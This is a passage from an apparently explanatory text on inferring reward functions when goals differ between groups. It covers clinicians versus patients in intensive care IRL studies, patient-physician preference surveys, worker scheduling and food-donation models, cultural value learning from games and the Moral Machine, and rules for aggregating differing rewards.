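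These results fail if the experts' rewards differ, because the unknown reward no longer drops out of the equations. Suppose the doctor in the second clinic has weights of (3, −1) and prescribes the strong dose at 45% of visits. An analyst who assumes a common goal replaces 0.35 with −0.19 in the second equation and gets weights of about (11, −3.2). These weights fit both clinics' records exactly, but they make a normal month worth more than twice what it is worth to either doctor.

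Differences in consistency also distort the estimated weights. If the second doctor has weights of (5, −1) but a β of 2, she prescribes the strong dose at 67% of visits. The same calculation then gives weights of about (1.1, 0.4), which describe doctors who like prescribing strong doses. Adding more experts doesn't help if each may have a different reward function, because each expert adds both an equation and an unknown reward for every state and action.

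The solution is to observe the same person in different environments. Rolland and colleagues suggest following one expert whose environment changes over time. If every doctor worked in both clinics, the analyst could solve the two equations for each doctor and see how the weights vary between doctors. This assumes that a doctor's goals, consistency and discount factor stay the same when she changes clinics, and that she knows how well the dose works in each one. The hospital could get similar data without moving anyone, by comparing what each doctor prescribes before and after a new version of the drug changes the odds of success.

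## Doctors and patients, managers and employees

The hospital would learn more about its doctors' goals by comparing prescriptions before and after a change in the drug, but almost nothing about its patients' goals, because doctors write the prescriptions even though the results affect patients. Similarly, in many workplaces, managers draw up the rosters for the shifts that employees work. Records of such decisions contain plenty of evidence about the reward functions of the group that makes them and very little about those of the group that they affect.

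### Groups that are affected but do not act

In the general model, the analyst learns about a group's distribution of rewards, F_g, only from its members' decisions. If patients make no recorded decisions, the posterior for their distribution stays equal to the prior, however many records the hospital has.

Doctors do consider what patients want, so patients' goals can enter the records indirectly. Let Δ again be the reward for the aggressive treatment minus the reward for the gentle one. A simple model of a doctor treating patient i is

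Δ_record = (1 − α)Δ_doctor + αΔ̂ᵢ

Here Δ_doctor reflects the doctor's own priorities, Δ̂ᵢ is the doctor's estimate of the patient's difference, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight the doctor gives to that estimate. IRL on the prescriptions recovers only the total. A total of 0 fits a doctor with Δ_doctor = 1 who believes the patient's difference is −4 and gives this belief a weight of 0.2. It also fits a doctor with the same priorities who believes the difference is −1 and gives this belief a weight of 0.5. The patient's actual reward function does not appear in the formula, so if the doctor misjudges it, the mistake becomes part of the inferred reward.

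Patients give some evidence of their own preferences when they refuse an operation, stop taking a drug or miss an appointment. But they can only accept or refuse what a doctor offers, and those who stop taking a drug may be the ones who tolerate it worst. In intensive care, where researchers have done much of the clinical work on IRL, many patients are too ill to choose.

### Reward functions inferred from intensive care records

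In *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019) tried to infer the reward functions clinicians have in mind when they take patients off a ventilator and adjust sedatives. In *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, Templin, Song and colleagues (2026) describe this kind of research as recovering a single, implicit provider objective without using the preferences patients state about the same decisions.

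Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, tried to infer a reward function that most clinicians would accept, from records that also contain poor decisions. They used intensive care records from a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019, covering 4,488 patients with hypotension (low blood pressure) and 6,224 with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each disease, the method has four steps:

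1. Sort patients' vital signs and laboratory results into 200 states, and run maximum-entropy IRL on all the records to get a reward for each state, between −1 and 1.
2. For every decision, compute the expected reward of the next state under the treatment that the clinician gave. Subtract this from the expected reward under the treatment that the inferred reward function recommends.
3. Average these losses over each patient's record and delete the half of the records with the largest averages.
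4. Run IRL again on the remaining records.

The reason for step 3 is that a record with a few known poor decisions probably contains others that nobody has noticed. Step 2 is based only on the next state, so it can undervalue a treatment whose benefit comes later.

For hypotension, the result looks medically sensible. Lactate, which rises when tissues get too little oxygen, averaged 2.0 mmol/L in the 25 states with the highest rewards and 5.3 in the 25 with the lowest. The reward function for sepsis is harder to interpret. In the 25 states with the highest rewards, patients were breathing pure oxygen, which usually means they are very ill. The sepsis rewards also changed a lot between the first fit and the second.

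Bovenzi and colleagues then calculated how much each group of patients would gain from the consensus treatment. Among hypotension patients, the average gain was 0.0098 larger for Black patients than for white patients, 0.0138 larger for single patients than for married ones, and 0.0111 larger for patients on Medicaid (US public insurance for people with low incomes) than for those on Medicare (which mainly covers older people). All three differences are statistically significant, but each is less than 1% of the range from −1 to 1. Among sepsis patients, no difference between groups was significant. The paper's introduction reports the uneven gains for sepsis, but its results and discussion both report them for hypotension.

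Bovenzi and colleagues see the gap between Black and white patients as a sign of unequal care. They suggest that married patients may do better because they have someone to speak up for them, and that sepsis shows no gaps because its treatment guidelines are clearer. However, patients whose records were deleted were no more likely than the others to die in hospital. The researchers point out that death is a crude measure of care, but without a difference in deaths, there is little outside evidence that the deleted decisions were mistakes.

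Jeong, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference*, propose a more direct way to compare patient groups. They would learn a policy from how clinicians treat one group, such as men with sepsis, and apply it to women's records. The difference between the predicted and actual treatments would show how a woman's care differed from that of a man with the same measurements. They assembled 9,306 intensive care records from one hospital and records of 54,594 patients from a network of 12 hospitals.

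Their results so far come from behaviour cloning, not IRL. The model predicted clinicians' choices fairly well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In plots of average doses, women generally received less of the drugs that raise blood pressure than men did, but similar amounts of fluid. Jeong and colleagues leave measuring these gaps and evaluating their IRL models to future work. Even a precisely measured gap would not show that clinicians pursue different goals for men and women, because it could come from clinical observations missing from the record or from differences in what the two groups wanted.

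Clinicians' notes are another source of evidence. For *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) had a language model read the discharge summaries from 25,370 intensive care stays and score each stay from 1 to 5. They fitted a Bradley–Terry reward function to pairs of stays with different scores. Its totals had a correlation of 0.48 with the number of days a patient spent free of organ support, compared with 0.38 for a reward based only on survival. On a sample of 150 summaries, the language model agreed with three clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

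These notes describe recovery in more detail than a survival record, but they are still the clinician's account. The scoring scale also contains a judgement about what patients want. A score of 2 means death after a long or largely irreversible illness, and a score of 3 means survival with severe unresolved complications, so every survivor ranks above everyone who died. Some patients would reverse the order of these two outcomes. A reward function trained on the scores can't represent their preference, even if the language model processes more summaries.

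### What a consensus hides

A decision may depart from the consensus because the clinician made a mistake or because the patient asked for something unusual, and pruning treats both cases the same way.

Suppose the doctors in the treatment example let every patient decide, and each patient's record contains two decisions. As before, 70% of patients are type A, with Δ = 1, and 30% are type B, with Δ = −4. IRL on all the records gives a pooled difference of 0.07, so the aggressive treatment looks slightly better and every gentle choice counts as a small mistake. Deleting the worst half of the records removes all the patients who chose the gentle treatment twice and more than half of those who chose it once. Type B falls from 30% of the patients to 1%. Running IRL again on the remaining records gives a difference of 1.9, almost twice the true value even for type A. No patient in this example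 chose badly on purpose or through a misunderstanding, and pruning made the inferred reward worse for everyone.

Bovenzi and colleagues also tried keeping 20% and 80% of the records and found the same trends, which suggests that the results do not depend on the exact cut-off. The matching trends aren't evidence that the deleted records were mistakes, since a minority with different goals would stand out at any cut-off. Bovenzi and colleagues acknowledge that a clear consensus may not exist and that an inaccurate first fit could make the method delete relevant data.

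Clinicians may not agree on how to treat hypotension, because many intensive care units have no specific protocol for it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, developed a method for finding situations in which clinicians make very different treatment choices. In such situations, an average reward function may not describe any of the clinicians.

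The "gains" of different patient groups have a related problem, because the reward function inferred from clinicians is also used to measure benefit. The larger figure for Black patients means that their treatment fell further short by that measure, not that they would prefer the consensus treatment. An analyst could partly investigate their preferences by checking, before deleting the unusual records, whether those records belong to a few clinicians or to patients with documented wishes, such as an order not to resuscitate. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, recommends that studies document who chose the objective and whose outcomes count.

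### How far patients and clinicians disagree

This matters mainly when doctors and patients want different things. The best evidence on whether they do comes from discrete choice experiments, in which people choose between hypothetical treatments that differ in attributes such as survival, side effects and cost. The analyst estimates a weight for each attribute, usually with a logit model like the Boltzmann models described earlier. Researchers set the options, so they can give patients and clinicians the same choices.

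*Do patients and health care providers have discordant preferences...?* (Harrison, Milbers and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 38 papers that gave such experiments to both patients and providers, covering 16 interventions and 26 conditions. It counted 28 cases of mixed agreement and disagreement, 12 of disagreement and only four of agreement. These total 44, so some papers were probably counted more than once. Providers tended to rank treatment outcomes and the organisation of care higher than patients did, while patients ranked the process of treatment higher.

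In a study of cholesterol-lowering drugs that Templin and colleagues cite, patients ranked the method and frequency of taking the drug second and third out of six attributes, behind only the risk of liver damage. Providers ranked the same two attributes last. If a doctor chose treatments by the providers' priorities, the records would make it seem that the burden of daily injections, for example, hardly matters.

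*Differences between physician and patient preferences for cancer treatments* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023) reviews 37 studies that compared the two groups, 23 of them discrete choice experiments. Health benefit was often the top priority for both. Patients again ranked the treatment process higher than physicians did, while physicians ranked side effects higher. But patients also ranked health benefit higher, which seems to conflict with Harrison and colleagues' finding that providers care more about outcomes. The two reviews cover different diseases and categorize attributes differently, and the direction of disagreement probably depends on both.

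Rankings also don't show how large a disagreement is. In some of the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, researchers instead asked people for the exact point at which they would switch from one treatment to another. The table shows five of these thresholds.

| Question | Physicians | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Rectal cancer: risk of regrowth within five years that they would accept to avoid major surgery | 5% | 20% |
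| Endometrial cancer: extra five-year survival they would need to accept chemotherapy on top of radiotherapy | 5% | 10% |
| Endometrial cancer: five-year recurrence rate at which they would accept surgery without vaginal radiotherapy | 10% | 2% |
| Endometrial cancer: risk of recurrence they would accept to avoid removal of lymph nodes | 2.75% | 3% |
| Lung cancer: years of life they would need with chemotherapy, if they would live five years without it | 5.9 | 5.9 |

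How patients' preferences differ from doctors' depends on the treatment. Patients would take a larger risk than doctors to avoid rectal surgery, but a smaller one to avoid vaginal radiotherapy. The two groups gave the same answer about lung chemotherapy.

A threshold also estimates the ratio between two weights, and the analyst can compare this ratio across groups without knowing how consistently people choose. If the rectal operation removed all risk of regrowth, a patient with a threshold of 20% would dislike the operation a fifth as much as a regrowth, and a physician with a threshold of 5% would dislike it a twentieth as much. Relative to regrowth, the patients therefore gave four times as much weight to avoiding the operation as the physicians did. But the study questioned 363 physicians by post and 50 patients face to face, which may account for some of the difference.

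Clinicians may know patients' preferences even if they don't share them. Mühlbacher, Stoll and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating the concordance of physician judgments and patient preferences on AIDS/HIV therapy*, asked German physicians what their HIV patients would want from treatment, rather than what they themselves preferred. The physicians' answers closely matched the patients' own. Most of the physicians surveyed treat many HIV patients, so the match may be weaker where doctors and patients know each other less well. In the formula above, these physicians' Δ̂ᵢ is accurate on average, but the study does not measure α, the weight they give it when they prescribe.

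Comparisons between group averages do not show how much the groups overlap. Harrison and colleagues found that researchers rarely examined variation within each group in a consistent way, and recommended that future studies do so. For some diseases, there are still few data comparing the groups. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Patient, Physician, and Caregiver Preferences for Lung Cancer Treatment*, found 18 discrete choice experiments on lung cancer treatment, but only three surveyed both patients and physicians. Other groups may also have a stake. Fifer, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Alignment of preferences in the treatment of multiple myeloma*, compared the preferences of patients, carers, physicians and nurses in Australia.

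### Adding patients to the model

Surveys could supply the evidence about patients that treatment records lack. In a joint model, the analyst estimates one distribution of weights for doctors and another for patients:

P(all data) = Π_doctors P(treatment records | F_doctors) × Π_patients P(survey answers | F_patients)

The patients' distribution no longer depends only on the prior. Part of the work has already been done. Of the 18 lung cancer studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed, ten used mixed logit and four used latent class models, which sort people into types. Most of the studies asked each person 10 to 14 questions, which is too few to estimate several weights precisely for one person but enough, with partial pooling, to estimate them better than the group average does.

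If the same patients appear in both datasets, the analyst can also find out how far doctors follow their patients' wishes. Suppose the hospital surveys patients before treatment and finds that some have Δ = 1 and others have Δ = −4. One doctor gives the aggressive treatment to 73% of the first group and 50% of the second, which corresponds to differences of 1 and 0 in the records. The formula then gives two equations:

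(1 − α)Δ_doctor + α = 1

(1 − α)Δ_doctor − 4α = 0

Subtracting the second from the first gives α = 0.2, so Δ_doctor = 1. The doctor's own priorities favour the aggressive treatment, and the patient's wishes count for a fifth of the decision. If the doctor had treated both groups alike, α would be 0.

This calculation assumes that the doctor knows what each patient wants. A doctor who cares about patients' wishes but never asks about them would also treat both groups alike. To find out whether a doctor doesn't care or doesn't know, the hospital could ask doctors to predict their patients' survey answers, as Mühlbacher and colleagues did, and use the predictions as Δ̂ᵢ. The calculation also assumes that one unit of reward means the same in the survey as in the records, which may be false if patients answer hypothetical questions less consistently than doctors prescribe.

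The survey and the records must also share features. Bovenzi and colleagues' reward function depends on measurements such as lactate, but patients care about lactate only for what it means for their health. A joint model would therefore need a medical model that converts each state into outcomes patients can judge, such as the chance of survival or of long-term disability. The survey should also let patients refuse every option, which only two of the 18 lung cancer studies did. Otherwise a patient who wants no treatment has to pick one, and the answer looks like a preference for it.

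Some patients can't answer at all. A hospital could survey people who have recovered from sepsis, but this would leave out those who died, and survivors of aggressive treatment may view it more favorably because they survived. Asking relatives would cover more patients, but it would again measure someone else's view of the patients' interests.

Existing methods cover only parts of such a model. Templin and colleagues describe Latent Utility Q-Learning, which estimates each patient's weights on several outcomes, for instance from a preference survey, and looks for the treatment policy that suits those weights. It doesn't model what clinicians want. Surveys can also help individual patients directly. *Trade-offs between overall survival and side effects* (2024) mentions discrete choice experiments that researchers have built into decision aids, one for people having a knee replacement and another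 for people with early rheumatoid arthritis. A doctor could then use the patient's answers instead of guessing, and use the group distribution for preferences the answers don't cover.

Templin and colleagues' own method, PiPrO, computes one prediction from a patient or community description of a case and another from a physician's description, then mixes them with a single weight that it learns from feedback. They tested it on 10,000 simulated cases. Making the community's feedback less reliable moved the weight towards the physicians, and making the physicians' feedback more biased moved it towards the community.

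However, each simulated case had one correct outcome, such as whether the patient would take the medicine, and the two sides differed only in the errors in their feedback. The weight therefore measures which side's feedback is more reliable, not how their goals differ. The learned weight was often a poor choice even for predicting the outcome. When only one side's feedback was faulty, the weight tended to move close to 0 or 1, although a roughly equal mix gave the smallest prediction error.

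### Shift workers and food donations

Running IRL on a company's rosters raises the same difficulty as running it on hospital records. The rosters reflect what managers want and what they think employees want. Employees make their own choices when they swap shifts or resign, but someone who needs the job may keep working a schedule they dislike.

Lee, Nigam and colleagues (2021), in *Participatory Algorithmic Management*, therefore asked workers directly. They studied scheduling with 25 shift workers and three managers. The workers used pairwise comparisons and rankings to build two kinds of model. A work preference model describes the schedules a worker wants for themselves. A managerial fairness model describes how the worker thinks a manager should divide resources, such as desirable shifts, among several people.

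The workers' preferences about their own schedules varied widely, but their views on fairness were more alike. A company trying to satisfy its employees would therefore need a separate reward function for each person's schedule, but perhaps only one for the rule for settling scheduling conflicts. The workers also reported that building the models helped them discover what they preferred, so some of their answers may have formed during the study. The study included only three managers, so it can't show how managers' goals vary or how far they differ from those of employees.

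*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) included people on every side of a decision. The researchers worked with a non-profit that collects surplus food and sends volunteers to deliver it to other organisations. Each donation needs a recipient, and the nearest organisation is often not the one in greatest need. Donors, recipient organisations, volunteers and the non-profit's staff each built a model of their own judgement. They either compared pairs of possible recipients, and an algorithm learned the weights from their choices, or wrote explicit rules. For each new donation, every model ranks the possible recipients and a voting rule combines the rankings.

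Participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs. The researchers report that taking part made the process seem fairer, that the algorithm distributed donations better, and that the exercise exposed inconsistencies in how the organisation made decisions. Past delivery records would have shown only the staff's decisions, so most of these models contain information that IRL could not have recovered from those records.

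But the models describe what people think is right, which can differ from what they want for themselves. A volunteer may believe that a distant food bank should get the donation and still prefer a short drive. Someone predicting which deliveries volunteers will accept would need their personal reward functions, and could learn those from the trips they take and turn down. For deciding who should receive the food, the volunteers' judgements are more relevant than their driving records.

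## Learning the values of different cultures from behaviour

Doctors and patients rarely face the same decisions, but researchers can put people from different cultures in the same situation, such as an online game, and fit a reward function to each group's behaviour.

### Helping another cook

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) learned the values of two cultural groups from the behaviour of 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino. Earlier research describes Latinos as more collectivist on average, so the researchers expected the Latino participants to help more.

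Each participant controlled a cook in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. They had 60 seconds to deliver as many onion soups as possible, and each soup took three onions. The participant's onions were close to the stove, but a second cook, in the other half of the kitchen, had to walk much further for theirs. The participant could leave an onion on a counter between the two halves for the other cook, but doing so left less time to make their own soup. The other cook kept asking for help, and participants did not know that it was a computer program.

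In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The difference is statistically significant.

Participants then played a round on the harder side. Half played with a program that gave them onions, and half with one that never did. When they returned to the easier side, those who had received onions shared about twice as much as before, while the others' sharing hardly changed. In this last round, the difference between Latino and White participants was no longer significant. Sharing therefore depended on recent experience as well as background. The participants who received help may have become more generous, or they may only then have noticed how useful an onion on the counter is.

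### One reward function for each group

Oliveira and colleagues divided the first round into 2,958 short records. Each starts when a participant picks up an onion and ends when they put it in their own pot or on the shared counter. Participants shared the onion in 476 of these records, or 16%. They used maximum-entropy IRL, with a small neural network instead of a linear reward, to fit one reward function to all the Latino participants' records and another to all the White participants' records. For comparison, they fitted two more, one to records that ended in sharing and one to records that didn't.

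The network takes 18 numbers as input. Fourteen describe where the cook is standing or facing. The other four say whether there are onions in the pot, on the counter, in the cook's hands or in the other cook's hands. To compare the reward functions, the researchers rescaled the rewards and computed

sharing ratio = average reward per step while sharing an onion / average reward per step while cooking one

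The reward function fitted to sharing alone had the highest ratio, followed by the Latino group's, the White group's and the one fitted to records without sharing. The weights on individual features differed in the same direction. If onions in the cook's own pot are worth 1, an onion in the other cook's hands is worth 0.27 under the Latino group's reward function and 0.08 under the White group's. The first weight is more than three times the second, but Latino participants shared only 1.7 times as much as White participants, so the weights exaggerate the difference in the groups' behaviour.

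Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained to copy each group's actions would also reproduce that group's average behaviour. They give two reasons for learning rewards instead. The first is the usual one, that a reward function still applies in new situations, though here only if the same features occur in those situations. The second is that designers can inspect the value of each feature and notice if the system has learned something undesirable, such as a prejudice common in the group.

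### New kitchens and a donation task

The researchers tested the first of these reasons by using the learned reward functions in six new kitchens without further training. Helping took fewer steps than cooking in three of them, more steps in two, and about the same number in one. The Latino group's reward function had the higher sharing ratio in all six.

This evidence is weaker than it may seem because no people played in the new kitchens, so there is no human behaviour to compare with the predictions. The researchers also did not test a copying agent there, and one that used the same 18 inputs might have done as well. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that a reward function will transfer to new environments if the data come from environments that differ enough in how actions change the state. But all the records in the cooking study came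 from one kitchen, where a reward for walking towards the counter can explain the same choices as a reward for the other cook having an onion. The two rewards can lead to different behaviour when the counter moves.

The second test used a donation game instead of cooking. At each of 100 steps, an agent with some money could keep it or donate one unit to a poorer agent. Both had random expenses, and the first agent occasionally received a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units, compared with 2 for the other. To reuse the learned weights, the researchers treated "other agent has onion" as a case of "other agent has the resource", and "onions in pot" as a case of "I have the resource". They also added a penalty of 1 for running out of money. The agent with the Latino group's weights donated more often, including when the researchers changed the length of the game and the size of the expenses.

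The researchers made these links between features by hand, as they acknowledge. The second link is questionable, because an onion in the pot is progress towards a soup, and the input for an onion in the cook's own hands would have been a more literal match for having a resource. Given the links, the result follows almost automatically. An agent that runs out of money loses the reward of 1 for having some and receives a penalty of 1, a total loss of 2. Keeping the other agent in money for a step earns a reward of 0.27 with one set of weights and 0.08 with the other. Ignoring discounting, an agent with the first set will accept a risk of running out of up to about 13% in exchange for that step, and an agent with the second only up to 4%.

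Oliveira and colleagues suggest testing whether people's generosity also carries over in this way by giving the donation task to Latino and White participants. They say that a mismatch would mean the system is "culturally misaligned". They also cite a study in which Maasai men played a trust game differently when the experimenter described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

More recent evidence also suggests that priorities depend on the situation. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected questionnaire answers and written judgements from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They tested whether a person's answers about their general values predicted which of two values that person would put first in a concrete situation. The predictions were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.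 A language model translated the values in the written judgements into the questionnaire's categories, and its mistakes may have lowered this figure. On average, people also gave conformity more weight than self-direction in questions about law and rights, but much less in questions about their own life choices.

### How much the two groups overlap

The standard deviation of onions shared per soup was 0.28 among Latino participants and 0.21 among White participants. The difference between the averages, 0.10, is therefore only about 0.4 standard deviations. By the earlier formula, the difference between groups accounts for about 4% of the total variance. Predicting each person's sharing from their group's average instead of the overall average would reduce the typical error only from 0.243 to 0.238.

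In both groups, the standard deviation of the number of onions shared is larger than the average, and nobody can share fewer than zero. Most people in each group must therefore have shared far fewer onions than the largest sharers, so "the Latino reward function" may not describe a typical Latino participant. Fitting all the records together also gives more influence to participants who moved more onions.

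Some of the spread is chance, because each participant delivered only about ten onions in the first round. Researchers could estimate how much from the data, because participants who met the unhelpful program played the same round twice and their average hardly changed. If those who shared most in the first round also shared most in the last, the covariance between the two rounds would measure stable differences between people, as with repeated survey questions. Other researchers could then fit a distribution of rewards for each group, since Oliveira and colleagues have published their data and code.

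The groups also differed in gender balance, with women making up 78% of the White participants and 52% of the Latino participants. Men shared more than women. The researchers report that the effect of gender was twice as large as the difference between the cultural groups, but that Latino participants still shared significantly more with gender, age and politics controlled for. They controlled for these factors when comparing behaviour but not when fitting the reward functions, so part of the gap between 0.27 and 0.08 may be due to gender.

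Oliveira and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept. It covers two groups and one kind of behaviour, and the stakes were low because participants were paid the same however many soups they delivered. The researchers didn't ask what participants believed or intended. The study seems to have no published replication yet.

### Offers in the Ultimatum Game

An earlier study, *A Cultural Decision-Making Model for Negotiation based on Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Nouri, Georgila and Traum, 2012), compared four countries by modelling the Ultimatum Game. In this game, a proposer suggests how to divide $100 and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. Real responders often reject low offers, although a responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount.

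People with the same goals may make different offers. Someone who offers half may care about fairness, or may want as much money as possible and expect responders to reject anything less. Nouri and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by modelling the partners as well as the players. Their data came from a 1991 experiment in the United States, Japan, Israel and Yugoslavia, which measured how often players made each offer and how often responders accepted it. They built simulated proposers and responders for each country from these figures, had them play five rounds together, and used the results as demonstrations.

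They then applied Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. The features describe the player's own gain, the other player's gain, the ratio between the two gains, the smaller gain, and the total each player has won so far. The table shows how far the resulting offers were from the human ones, measured by KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. The last column gives the best result for a model trained on data from a different country.

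| Proposers | Random weights | Own money only | Own country's weights | Best model from another country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.95 | 19.82 | 2.84 | 1.05 (Japan) |
| Japan | 4.01 | 4.86 | 0.74 | 2.04 (Israel) |
| Israel | 3.68 | 16.11 | 1.29 | 1.06 (Japan) |
| Yugoslavia | 9.28 | 3.49 | 1.73 | 1.96 (Japan) |

Models with the learned weights always did better than models that cared only about money, including for responders, where their divergences were 0.10 to 0.16, compared with 0.25 to 0.37 for money alone. The evidence that the weights are specific to particular cultures is less clear. The Japanese model matched American and Israeli proposers better than those countries' own models did, and Nouri and colleagues suspect that some of their algorithms had not fully converged.

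In a second experiment, Nouri and colleagues used the reward function learned for one country to train a new player against partners from another. A country's own reward function gave the best match in all eight combinations of country and role, although Israel's did equally well for American and Japanese responders. They conclude that cultures differ in their goals as well as their conventions.

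The experiment does not support a conclusion this strong. A reward function fitted against one country's partners may fail against another's even if both countries have the same goals, because IRL leaves the reward ambiguous and errors in it appear when the environment changes. A fairer test would fit a single reward function to all four countries and check how much worse it does than separate ones. The model is also very flexible, because it pairs each feature with every possible offer. The 33 features listed in the paper give a proposer 363 weights, not counting those for past winnings. Such a reward function can match a country's behaviour by rewarding the offers that are common there, without explaining why people make them.

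The simulated proposers draw each offer from their country's published frequencies, so the data also do not show how individuals within a country differ. No method could recover a distribution of reward functions across individuals from these data.

### Individual and group weights in the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine, a website about dilemmas for self-driving cars, records each individual's judgements. In a typical session, a visitor judges 13 scenarios in which a car's brakes have failed. The car can stay on course or swerve, and different characters die depending on which it does. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) analysed these judgements with a hierarchical model in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*.

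The model first converts the characters and circumstances in each outcome, such as two old men or a red light, into 18 features f, such as "old" or "female". For person i in group g,

P(i chooses to swerve) = 1 / (1 + exp(−wᵢ · (f_swerve − f_stay)))

wᵢ ~ Normal(w_g, Σ_g)

The first line is the Bradley–Terry model. In the second, w_g is the group's average weight on each feature. The diagonal of the covariance matrix Σ_g shows how much members' weights on each feature vary, and the other entries show which weights vary together.

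An invented example shows what Σ_g adds to the average. Suppose that in two countries the average weight on saving a younger person instead of an older one is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in the first country and 2 in the second. If everyone judges one such dilemma, 62% of people in the first country and 58% in the second will save the younger person, so the countries look almost the same. But fewer than 1% of people in the first country give more weight to the older person, compared with 40% in the second.

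The off-diagonal entries help infer an individual's weights. Kim and colleagues expect people who value infants highly to value pregnant women highly too. If the correlation between these weights were 0.8, knowing a person's weight for infants exactly would reduce the variance in the estimate of their weight for pregnant women by 64%, even if they had never judged a scenario with a pregnant woman.

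Kim and colleagues fitted the hierarchical model to 1,287 judgements from 99 people in Denmark and found that individual Danes' weights varied around the national average. They then tested its predictions on groups of 4 to 128 people drawn at random from the whole website. The model learned from each person's first eight judgements and predicted the other five, and its accuracy rose with group size. Models with one set of weights for everyone also improved with more people, but remained less accurate. A model that treated each person separately did not improve, because it did not use other people's answers. The hierarchical model was also more accurate than this one, although part of its advantage may come from allowing correlated weights, which the separate model did not.

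In 22,451 judgements by 1,727 people in the United States, responses took longer when the model's estimated probability of swerving was close to one half. The model had not used response times, so this is some independent evidence that its estimates reflect how difficult people found a dilemma.

The prediction test treated each random sample as a single group, whatever countries its members came from. It shows that information about other people helps predict a person's judgements, but not that information about the person's compatriots helps more. The data are also judgements about imaginary accidents, so they may not predict what the same people would do, or what they would want a car to do for them.

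### Applying a group's average to one person

Like the labels "doctor" and "patient", a cultural label matters most for people whose behaviour has been observed only a few times. If a participant in the cooking study shared none of ten onions, partial pooling would combine that record with the group's average instead of inferring an infinite dislike of sharing. A later paper, *Culture-specific models of negotiation for virtual characters* (Nouri, Georgila and Traum, 2014), likewise proposes using cultural norms as an approximation when nothing else is known about someone. It also notes that individuals may differ considerably from these norms.

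How much the label matters depends on how quickly the system replaces it with evidence about the person. If k is the weight on the person's own record, as in the earlier formula for partial pooling, and is the same in both groups, then changing someone's label changes their estimate by

(1 − k) × (difference between the group averages)

With the averages from the cooking study, a label changes the estimate by 0.10 onions per soup for a person with no record, by 0.05 when k is 0.5 and by 0.01 when k is 0.9. A system that stores only one reward function for each group keeps k at zero, however long it observes someone, so it would still assign the White group's reward function to a White participant who shared every onion.

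The people who build such systems may intend them to work this way. In the University of Washington's account of the cooking study, senior author Rajesh Rao suggests that a company could fine-tune a model on a culture's values before deploying it there. *CultureRL* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for chatbots, but constructs the reward from a survey instead of inferring it from behaviour. For each of nine countries, it turns the most common answers to 62 questions into statements of the country's norms. A language model then rewards the chatbot for responses that support a relevant norm and penalises those that contradict one. If most people in a country thought that work should come before leisure, the chatbot would learn to take their side with everyone there, whether the majority was 55% or 95%.

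Large differences within groups are normal. In *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018) surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries about altruism, trust, patience and attitudes to risk, and found that preferences varied more within countries than between them. In the four Asian cultures that Yao and colleagues studied, demographic groups within a culture differed by an average of 0.306 on the values questionnaire, compared with 0.354 between cultures. A sample of mostly young or mostly urban people could therefore misrepresent a culture almost as badly as a sample from another country.

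Yao and colleagues also asked participants to describe their own values and the values they thought their community held. The two descriptions were similar but not the same. When the researchers had language models imitate members of each culture, the models' answers varied less than people's and were usually closer to the perceived community values than to the personal ones. Using such simulations in place of people would make a culture look more uniform than it is.

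*CRISP*, a 2026 project on culturally appropriate chatbot behaviour, warns against making assumptions about behaviour from cultural identity alone. An analyst can test how much a group label improves predictions by fitting a hierarchical model with and without it and comparing the results for people left out of the fitting. The same test can compare labels. In the cooking study, gender might predict sharing better than ethnicity does, and a person's own first few choices might predict it better than either.

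## Choosing an action for groups with different rewards

Even a perfect estimate of how rewards vary between people does not determine what a system should do. In the treatment example, the reward difference Δ in favour of the aggressive treatment is 1 for type A (70% of people) and −4 for type B (30%). If a hospital must adopt one treatment for everyone, it needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many reward functions into one decision.

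### What the rules recommend

Let p_g be the share of people in group g, and let R_g(a) be their reward for treatment a. The groups are the two types. For now, assume the gentle treatment has a reward of 0 for everyone.

| Rule | What it chooses | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | The treatment with the highest Σ_g p_g R_g(a) | Gentle, because the aggressive one averages −0.5 |
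| Worst-off group (maxmin) | The treatment with the highest min_g R_g(a) | Gentle, because the aggressive one leaves type B at −4 |
| Majority vote | The treatment that more than half of people prefer | Aggressive, with 70% |
| Borda count | The treatment with the highest average win rate in people's comparisons | Aggressive, with 51.7% |
| Pareto optimality | Any treatment that no alternative improves on for one group without harming another | Either |
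| Separate policies | The treatment with the highest R_g(a) for each group | Aggressive for type A, gentle for type B |

The main argument for averaging is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. According to the summary in *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), if everyone has the same beliefs about what each policy will lead to, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a fixed weighted sum of people's utilities. With equal weights, this is the same as maximising the average, but the theorem doesn't show that the weights should be equal. The usual objection to averaging is that small gains for many people can outweigh a disaster for a few. If Δ for type A were 2 instead of 1, the average would be +0.2, and the hospital would choose the aggressive treatment even though type B would still lose 4.

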